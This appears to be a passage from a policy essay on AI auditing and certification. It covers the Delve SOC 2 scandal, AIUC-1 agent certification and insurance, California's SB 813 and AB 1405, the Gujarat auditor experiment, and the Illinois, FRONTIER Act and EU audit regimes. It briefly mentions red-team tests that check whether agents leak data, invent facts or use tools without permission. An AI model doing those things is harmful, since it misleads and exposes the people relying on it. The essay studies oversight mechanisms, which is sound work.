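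Hackers soon planted malware in the open-source code of LiteLLM, a Delve customer whose software connects applications to AI models. TechCrunch's *Another customer of troubled startup Delve suffered a big security incident* reports that an incident at Context AI, also a customer, led to a data breach at the hosting company Vercel. These attacks are weak evidence about Delve's reports. Among more than 1,000 companies, a few will probably be attacked in any year, and even a genuine SOC 2 report doesn't guarantee that a company will avoid an attack.

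TechInformed reports that Delve offered its customers free re-audits and independent penetration tests, in which specialists try to break into a system. Y Combinator asked Delve to leave, and Garry Tan, Y Combinator's chief executive, cited a breakdown of trust. Hills notes in *$300M Startup Delve Dropped by Y Combinator After Compliance Scandal Claims* that the allegations were still contested at that point.

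LiteLLM kept using automation but replaced Delve with Vanta, a larger vendor, and said it was also looking for its own independent auditors (Dholakia, in *LiteLLM + Vanta*). It has since announced an updated Type 2 report. Sacra's *$300M/year SOC 2 for AI* expected the scandal to help established vendors such as Vanta, since Delve's customers would need to redo their audits.

### Did cheaper evidence weaken the audits?

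If the allegations are true, the damage came more from weakened judgement by the auditor than from how easily evidence could be collected. Software can cut the time an auditor spends collecting records almost to nothing, but it cuts the time needed to think about them much less. For example, an accounting firm with ten examiners, each working 1,800 hours a year, can spend 90 hours on each report if it signs 200 a year. If a vendor sends it enough customers for 2,000 reports, it has nine hours for each, including the writing.

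Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements*, published in April 2026, describes how a vendor can gain influence over the auditor. The vendor might supply most of the audit firm's clients, set the deadline, or sell the audit as part of a package and fix the fee. Some contracts give the vendor a right to observe the audit, require the auditor to pay for access to evidence, or forbid the two from criticising each other. The AICPA's ethics rules require an auditor to turn down the work if safeguards can't reduce such threats to an acceptable level, but an auditor who depends on one vendor for clients will lose substantial income by doing so.

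Buyers contribute to the problem when they ask only whether a report exists. Suppose a careful audit costs $40,000 and a superficial one costs $10,000, and the supplier wants a contract that would earn it $500,000. If no buyer reads the report, the extra $30,000 does not help the supplier win the contract. The careful audit pays for itself only if it reduces the chance of losing the contract by more than 6 percentage points. The supplier may also want to know about its own weaknesses, but a start-up that is short of money can easily put that off.

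Even a careful buyer may miss a boilerplate report, because a single report can look sensible on its own. Terry O'Brien of the audit firm Schellman told the Journal of Accountancy that the boilerplate is obvious to anyone who compares five reports from the same firm. Customers can rarely make that comparison because the reports are confidential, and in Delve's case it became possible only after a leak. A body that received every report could run a simple text-comparison program as a cheap automated check on the human auditors.

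The AICPA now does something similar by hand. Accounting firms that perform this work must undergo peer review, in which other accountants inspect a selection of their audits. In May 2026, the institute warned reviewers that inspecting one SOC 2 audit is often not enough. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* says a reviewer who sees warning signs, such as unreasonably short timelines, may select about five audits from different partners and compare them. If the risk assessments, sample sizes and test procedures are identical because nobody adapted them to the client, the audits don't meet professional standards. AICPA staff planned to contact the leaders of these reviews early in the process, starting in June.

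However, a new firm's first peer review is ordinarily not due until 18 months after it enrols (Pearlman, *The Gap in AICPA Peer Review for New CPA Firms*). A firm that signed 2,000 reports a year could issue 3,000 before anyone inspected its work, while truthfully telling customers that it was enrolled in the programme.

Traditional auditors have a commercial reason to distrust cheap competitors. Accounting Today's *SOC 2 reports reimagined* argues that auditors who shun the new tools to keep the work "hard" are missing a chance to add value beyond the paperwork. Security managers seem more worried. Fadilpašić (2026), in *87% of cybersecurity managers say quick compliance programs are actually increasing risk*, reports a survey with that result, but the survey measures opinion, not whether companies with quick reports have more breaches. An insurer with enough customers could compare breach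 rates between companies with quick reports and those without, which would be more useful than another survey.

IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that companies that relied on a flawed certification may themselves face legal and regulatory exposure.

### AIUC-1, a certificate for AI agents

Some buyers now want evidence about what an AI agent does. AIUC-1, launched in 2025 by the start-up Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), is an attempt to provide it. The standard has 51 requirements covering security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and effects on society. Plushcap's *What is AIUC-1 certification*, a summary of a guide by the voice-AI company ElevenLabs, says certification usually takes four to eight weeks:

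1. The company finds out which requirements it doesn't yet meet and fixes the gaps.
2. AIUC attacks the agent with simulated conversations and other technical tests, to see for example whether it leaks data, invents facts or uses a tool without permission.
3. An independent auditor collects evidence on the remaining requirements and writes a report.
4. AIUC issues a certificate for 12 months and repeats the technical tests every quarter.

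ElevenLabs' own agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories, according to ElevenLabs' *What is AIUC-1*. To judge how safe an agent is, a buyer would also need to know how many tests the agents failed, how AIUC chose the tests and how closely the tested agents resemble the one being sold.

| | SOC 2 | ISO/IEC 42001 | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the auditor examines | Controls over customers' data | The company's management of AI | A particular AI agent and the controls around it |
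| Who issues the result | A CPA firm | An accredited certification body | AIUC |
| Who oversees the auditor | The AICPA and state accountancy boards | An accreditation body | AIUC |
| Tests of the AI's behaviour | No | No | Yes |

An AIUC-1 certificate can cover less than it appears to. Zeltser notes in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the standard doesn't define "AI agent", so the company decides what counts as one and which to submit. Zeltser advises buyers to ask which tools, model versions and data the audit covered and to request the latest quarterly results. Some requirements on safety and social effects involve judgement, and a company may be able to meet those with documents alone.

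AIUC also has a conflict of interest. It writes the standard, approves the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that a certificate makes possible. Zeltser compares this to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them and the agencies inflated their ratings. AIUC's founders reply that the company would lose money on insurance claims if it certified unsafe agents.

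The strength of that reply depends on how much of the losses AIUC bears. TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026) reports that traditional insurers back the policy. If those insurers pay most of a claim while AIUC keeps the certification fees, AIUC has less reason to be strict. The insurers would then have more reason than AIUC to check its tests, much as a bank that buys a bond ought to check the rating.

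### What insurers have done so far

Insurers can respond to AI by refusing to cover it. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from businesses' general liability cover. A blanket exclusion treats careful and careless companies alike, so it gives companies no reason to prove they are careful. But it also creates demand for separate AI cover, which insurers could sell to companies that provide such proof.

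ElevenLabs announced such a policy in February 2026. It covers data leaks, as well as financial losses when an agent invents facts. It also covers agents that ElevenLabs' customers deploy. Coverager's *ElevenLabs secures AI agent insurance* reports that the company says its test results persuaded insurers to offer the policy. Cover therefore depends on certification, at least in this case. It is unclear whether a better score earns a lower premium or a higher limit. If every certified company pays the same price, a company that barely passes has no financial reason to improve.

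Rune Kvist, AIUC's co-founder, told Fortune (2025) that insurance "creates financial incentives to reduce the risk" and that insurers can often require customers to take particular steps. This is plausible, but one well-publicised policy can't show that insurance reduces the risks of AI. Better evidence would be insured agents causing fewer losses than similar uninsured ones, or an insurer withdrawing cover after a bad quarterly test.

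Miles Brundage of AVERI, an advocate of auditing, expects insurers to go much further. He predicts that they could demand an audit before covering a business that depends on AI, or before covering OpenAI, Anthropic or Google themselves. In an interview for *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (Kahn, 2026), he also expects pressure from large customers and from investors, who could sue if a listed developer had neglected audits and its share price collapsed after an accident. Brundage said insurance was "moving quickly" and that AVERI had talked to many insurers. AIUC is one of AVERI's donors, and both organisations would benefit if the prediction came true. METR got its inside access to Anthropic and OpenAI through agreements with the developers, without an insurer demanding it.

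### Pricing losses that have not happened yet

Insurers of AI agents have very few past claims to use in setting prices, whereas car insurers have millions. If an insurer has covered 100 similar agents for a year without a serious loss, the true chance of one could still be as high as 3% per agent per year (at that rate, the insurer would see no losses about one time in 20). For a policy that pays out $10 million, the expected cost could be anywhere from almost nothing to $300,000 a year. After 10,000 agent-years without a loss, the upper figure would fall to about $3,000, but by then the developers would probably have replaced the models several times.

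The best argument for AIUC's approach is that tests can substitute for some of the missing history. An insurer can run thousands of simulated conversations in a few weeks and repeat them when the model changes. The results measure how often an agent makes mistakes, but the price of insurance also depends on how much each mistake costs. An invented discount might cost a shop $20, while the same discount might cost an airline several million dollars if its agent offered it to every passenger.

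Losses that happen together are harder to insure. An insurer that covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance of a claim in any year, can expect an average of about ten claims a year. If the claims are independent, it will see more than 20 less than once in 500 years. If all the companies use the same model and the only danger is a flaw that affects them all, the average is still ten, but the insurer will see no claims in most years and 1,000 in about one year in a hundred, which could bankrupt it even after decades without a claim.

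Insurers can manage part of this risk without knowing the probability of a catastrophe. They can limit how much they pay on each policy, refuse to insure too many users of one model, and pass some of the risk to other insurers. They can also start by covering modest losses, such as those from wrong answers to customers, and raise the limits as they learn. Kvist's plan to track where agents go wrong would help them do so.

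If a policy has a limit of $10 million, the insurer pays the same whether an accident costs $10 million or $10 billion, so it has little financial reason to prevent the larger accident. It has good reason to pay for tests that catch common, moderately expensive mistakes, but almost none to pay for a difficult investigation into whether a model might one day cause a disaster. Anyone who wants an insurer to demand that investigation will have to find one willing to bear much more of the loss.

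## California's law on independent AI verifiers

Developers could be sued for any damage from an AI accident that their insurance doesn't cover, so protection from those lawsuits might persuade them to accept outside checks. California considered offering this protection in Senate Bill 813, by state senator Jerry McNerney. The version that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 creates a way for the state to recognise qualified verifiers, but gives developers much less protection in court than first considered.

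### From legal shield to piece of evidence

An early version of SB 813 would have had California's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models and applications. If someone sued over an injury or property damage, the court would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, according to the successive digests in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). The presumption was rebuttable, so the plaintiff could have overcome it with enough evidence. Much of that evidence, such as records of safety tests, would have been in the developer's files.

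The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) described the March 2025 version of the bill as "civil immunity" for certified AI. A rebuttable presumption is weaker than immunity, but both are open to the objection that a private body's certificate would have made it harder for injured people to win lawsuits, even if the body had missed the fault that injured them.

Later drafts dropped the presumption and put a new state commission in charge. The private bodies became independent verification organizations (IVOs), which would still have certified models, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. By July 2026, the commission was to write two sets of standards, one for complying with California law and a stricter one for safety, as the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee explained. The final law has no commission and no certificates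 for models. The Assembly passed it 67 to 6 and the Senate 39 to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026).

The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the state's Government Operations Agency to develop criteria for designating independent verification organizations (IVOs) by January 2028. The criteria must cover their expertise, staff, conflicts of interest and independence. The agency must also decide when to suspend or remove an IVO, for example for misleading reports or poor cybersecurity. The law doesn't require any developer to hire an IVO. If someone sues a developer, an audit that follows a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

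### What a developer gains by taking part

Suppose a developer has a 10% chance each year of facing a $50 million lawsuit, and a 40% chance of losing if sued. Its expected loss is $2 million a year. If certification gave it a presumption of reasonable care that cut its chance of losing to 20%, it would save $1 million a year, enough to justify a $500,000 audit. If the audit counted only as evidence and cut that chance to 36%, the developer would save $200,000 a year, which is less than the audit would cost.

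The final law's weaker protection gives developers less reason to commission an audit, but more reason to make sure that any audit they do commission is a good one. Under the presumption, a developer would have wanted the certificate even if the audit was superficial, and so would have had a reason to look for a lenient certifier. A court that treats the audit as evidence can consider how thorough it was and what the developer did about the findings. If the developer ignored a danger that the audit found, the audit could help the person suing.

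It isn't yet clear which audits will count. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the agency has another year after that to develop its criteria for verifiers. The law requires the agency to convene working groups on standards, including safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, but sets no date for adopting a standard that a model has to meet.

Fathom's *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance* lists three possible rewards for developers: a market advantage, legal certainty and protection from lawsuits, and insurance cover. Little legal protection is left, so the scheme depends mainly on customers and insurers to reward developers. But an IVO's annual report to the state has to cover only its methods, its governance and funding, and changes to its application. SB 813 doesn't require anyone to publish an IVO's findings about a particular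 company, so a developer can keep a bad assessment private. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. McNerney's office, calls the framework voluntary, so a developer that never commissions an assessment can easily justify that by saying assessments are optional.

### A registry for auditors

Newsom signed a companion law, Assembly Bill 1405, on the same day. From January 2029, anyone who sells or conducts a covered AI audit in California must register with the state, whereas IVO status is an optional mark of expertise. SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that assesses the controls an AI system needs to comply with state law. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors must also give the audited company a signed report, and the public will be able to report misconduct through the agency's website. The agency can remove an auditor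 from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general.

The legislature weakened one safeguard before passing the bill. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final version bars them from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are working on the audit. An auditor can therefore seek a job with the client once the report is finished, although other rules on independence still apply.

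The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reports the agency's estimate that running the registry would cost $5 million to $10 million a year under the 2025 version of the bill. Fees from auditors will cover some of this, but if only a few dozen firms register, the fees would have to be very high to cover all of it.

### Arguments for and against

Fathom, a nonprofit funded by philanthropists, developed the IVO model and has promoted it around the country. It argues that verifiers will compete to offer better evaluations, producing a "race to the top". This would happen if developers' customers could tell good evaluations from bad ones. If they can't, verifiers will compete to attract developers, who may prefer cheaper or more lenient evaluations. The accusations against Delve show how harmful such competition can be.

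The Omidyar Network (2026), a philanthropic and investment organisation, supported both California bills as complementary measures for safety and accountability. There is a good case for passing them together, because a registry can exclude dishonest auditors but does little to identify auditors skilled enough to assess an advanced model.

The industry's main objection is to compulsory audits. NetChoice (2026), a trade association for technology companies, told Illinois legislators that no recognised standards, certified auditors or established methods existed for auditing the safety of the most advanced models. It also said that terms such as "unreasonable catastrophic risk" were too vague to measure. Supporters of auditing accept part of this criticism. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says it is "notoriously difficult" to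 build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors intend.

California's law is a reasonable answer to NetChoice, because the state will choose its criteria before anyone has to meet them. But auditors learn largely by auditing, and a voluntary scheme may not give them enough work to learn from.

### Who pays the verifier

SB 813 lets an IVO accept payment from the company it assesses "at reasonable market rates". Neither the payment nor its amount can depend on the results. The IVO must also be independent of the company in its operations and management.

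This stops a developer from offering a bonus for a favourable report, but not from hiring a different verifier next year. Suppose a verifier earns $400,000 a year from a client and could keep the work for five more years. This year's fee is safe, but if a harsh report lowers the verifier's chance of keeping the client from 90% to 50%, the expected loss is 0.4 × 5 × $400,000, or $800,000, which is twice that fee. The verifier may also worry that other developers will hear about the report.

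The best evidence on how much this matters comes from pollution audits in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Certain polluting plants there had to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The regulator already certified auditors and limited how many plants each could audit.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe a two-year experiment with 473 of these plants in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. About half of the plants, chosen at random, kept the old system. For the others, the researchers made three changes:

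- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- They paid the auditors from a central fund, at a flat rate high enough to cover proper measurement.
- They sent independent technical staff to repeat some of the auditors' measurements.

In the second year they also paid auditors partly for accuracy.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of readings for particulates, the fine solids in smoke, were above the legal limit. Independent measurements put the figure at 59%. The auditors' readings clustered just under the limit, which is hard to explain by careless measurement. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit. Auditors who worked under both systems at once were more truthful about the plants that the researchers had assigned to them, which suggests that incentives explained much of the false reporting.

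The plants also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on a combined measure of air and water pollution, or about a fifth of the typical variation between plants. The worst polluters made most of the reductions. The drop in pollution matters more than the improvement in the reports, since accurate audits are of limited use to the public if nobody acts on them.

### What carries over to AI

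California adopted none of the three main changes made in Gujarat. Developers will choose and pay their verifiers, and the law doesn't provide for routine repeat assessments. Its ban on payment by results addresses a more blatant problem than the one in Gujarat, where auditors could lose clients by reporting truthfully. Because the researchers made the changes together, the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. If most of the benefit came from the repeat measurements, California could gain a lot by adding those without changing how verifiers are paid.

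Repeat measurements work well for pollution because the quantity is precise and the limit is a number. If inspectors repeat one in five readings, they have about an 89% chance of checking at least one of the ten readings an auditor falsified (1 − 0.8¹⁰). An AI verifier's benchmark results would be almost as easy to check, because a second verifier with access to the same model could rerun the tests. This inexpensive automated check could discourage the human auditor from falsifying results.

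It is much harder to check an opinion that a company's monitoring is adequate. Two teams might honestly disagree, as could have happened with METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic was improving its models. Regulators could still have a second team review a sample of assessments for careless reasoning and missing evidence, but they couldn't treat every disagreement as misconduct.

Random assignment also needs enough qualified auditors. With only three, a developer has a one-in-three chance of getting its favourite, and an auditor that offends one developer may still depend on a few others for most of its income. Changing auditors often would expose a developer's secrets to more people and lose what the previous team had learned about the company. A sensible compromise might be to assign an auditor for several years and prevent the developer from dismissing it during that time.

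Finally, plants in Gujarat had reason to fear an accurate report because the regulator could impose heavy penalties, including closure, but SB 813 doesn't require an IVO to send its findings about a developer to any regulator. Better incentives could make verifiers' reports more honest, but this may not make AI any safer unless courts, customers or insurers act on the reports.

### A clearinghouse between developers and auditors

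The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (September 2026) asks Congress to create a federal body that would accredit auditors, collect fees from developers and assign auditors to audits. This would separate the developer from the auditor much as the Gujarat experiment did. Private experts would do the audits, and the government would oversee the auditing firms directly. The paper compares this with crash tests and drug approval, where the public doesn't rely on manufacturers' own assessments.

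The fee would be optional for developers, which is the proposal's weak point. A developer that expects a bad result can stay out, although its absence would be noticeable. A developer that joins can also leave and stop paying after a bad audit, which gives it some influence over the clearinghouse. A compulsory fee would remove that influence.

A related plan in Tech Policy Press would have an independent nonprofit run a fund, partly because competitors that pool their money could otherwise face antitrust problems. The fund would define who qualifies as an assessor and which methods assessors may use. Either design could also give nonprofits such as METR a source of income besides donations.

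### Compulsory audits in Illinois and Congress

Illinois has gone further than California. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) describes the Illinois law, signed on 6 July 2026, as the first to require third-party audits of large developers of the most advanced models. The audits begin in 2028, and penalties can reach $3 million.

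The Illinois auditor checks whether a developer has followed its own published safety framework. *Show Your Work*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, defends this as a relatively modest requirement, given how contested safety benchmarks are, but says it will work only if developers publish concrete frameworks. An auditor can easily check a promise to test every model for help with biological weapons before release, but a promise to "take appropriate measures" is almost impossible to break. Developers therefore have a reason to make their promises vaguer.

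Members of Congress have proposed a stricter system. A draft of the Great American AI Act, released on 4 June 2026, would have required companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind to be audited every six months. The draft would also have frozen state laws on AI development for three years, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July, grew out of the same framework, according to a release from Rep. Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026).

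The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has two levels of audit. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would need a yearly audit of whether they had followed their own frameworks. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending would also need a federally licensed IVO to judge, at least every six months, whether their safeguards were adequate.

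"Adequate" means that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which is very hard to judge. Suppose a model would bring $1 billion in benefits but could cause $1 trillion in damage. A verifier that puts the chance of disaster at 1 in 10,000 calculates an expected loss of $100 million and approves the safeguards. One that puts it at 1 in 100 calculates $10 billion and rejects them. Nobody has good data on which estimate is right, so a developer would want to know a verifier's views before hiring it.

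The bill leaves that choice to the developer, but has several safeguards that California's law lacks:

- The IVO would send its report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't soften the findings first, as OpenAI could when it commented on METR's drafts.
- Officials could order a further assessment to reproduce or validate the findings, which comes close to the repeat measurements in Gujarat.
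- The developer would have to publish a redacted version, and officials could read the original to decide whether the redactions went too far.
- An IVO could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to lack adequate safeguards, unless it had reported the problem and the developer had failed to fix it.

The threat of losing a licence is probably weaker than it looks. If an unsafe developer has a 2% chance of a public failure each year, its lenient verifier has about a 90% chance of going five years without being exposed (0.98⁵). Verifiers would take the threat seriously only if officials often used their power to order further assessments. The bill would also protect licensed IVOs from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes. That protection may be necessary to attract any verifiers, but it removes another reason for them to be careful.

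OpenAI supports parts of the bill, including compulsory audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. A developer that already pays for outside evaluations stands to gain from a law that makes its competitors pay too. It might also gain from the bill's limits on state law. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office says the bill would stop states from imposing new auditing duties on developers for catastrophic risks, and names the Illinois law as a target. SB 813 would probably survive because it imposes no duties on developers.

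Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked Senate leaders in a letter on 16 September to require independent audits while preserving strong state laws. The FRONTIER Act had made little progress by then. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action on the bill after its referral to two House committees. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* on 17 September that even the AI bills that had cleared committee had not reached the House floor.

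### Self-assessment in the European Union

The EU's AI Act requires a "conformity assessment" before a company sells a high-risk AI system, but usually lets the company do the assessment itself. Under Article 43, developers assess their own systems for hiring, education, public benefits and loan underwriting, contrary to Kahn's statement that underwriting systems must undergo an external assessment. The developers check their quality controls and technical documents against the Act and sign a declaration.

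An outside body, called a "notified body", must take part in two main situations. The first is when the developer of a biometric system, such as remote facial recognition, hasn't fully applied the EU's official technical standards, or when none exist. The second is when AI is part of a product that already needs outside approval, as many medical devices do. National authorities designate notified bodies, but the developer normally chooses one and pays it.

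| | Who needs an outside check | What it examines | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 813 | Nobody | Risks of an AI system or model | Law, with criteria for verifiers due by January 2028 |
| Illinois | Large developers of the most advanced models | Compliance with the developer's own framework | Law, with audits from 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act | Large developers, with stricter checks for the largest | Compliance with the framework and, for the largest, whether safeguards are adequate | In House committees in September 2026 |
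| EU AI Act | Makers of some biometric systems and regulated products | Compliance with the Act's requirements | Law, with duties from December 2027 or August 2028 |

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that checking conformity would cost €3,000 to €7,500 for a typical high-risk system worth about €170,000, or roughly 2% to 4% of its value. Complying with the requirements would cost another €6,000 to €7,000. These estimates predate the final law and cover fairly small products. Outside checks look affordable at these prices, but the same amounts would pay for very little of METR's eleven weeks of work at Anthropic.

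The largest general-purpose models come under separate rules. Kahn reports that the EU's code of practice expects developers of models with "systemic risk" to give outside evaluators free access for testing. Free access removes one of the evaluators' costs, but they still need funding to pay their staff.

### A limited role for software

All of these schemes depend mainly on people, but some provide material for automated checks. SB 813 requires applicants for IVO status to list the benchmarks and technologies they plan to use, but doesn't favour any. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, so an assessor can search the logs for failures that staff never reported.

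The FRONTIER Act has the most direct provision. It would require developers to publish information about each new advanced model in a format that software can read, "to facilitate verification of model claims". A program could then compare every developer's reports and flag any safety test reported for one model but not the next. The comparison wouldn't show whether the developer had dropped the test because it no longer measured anything useful or because the new model had failed it.
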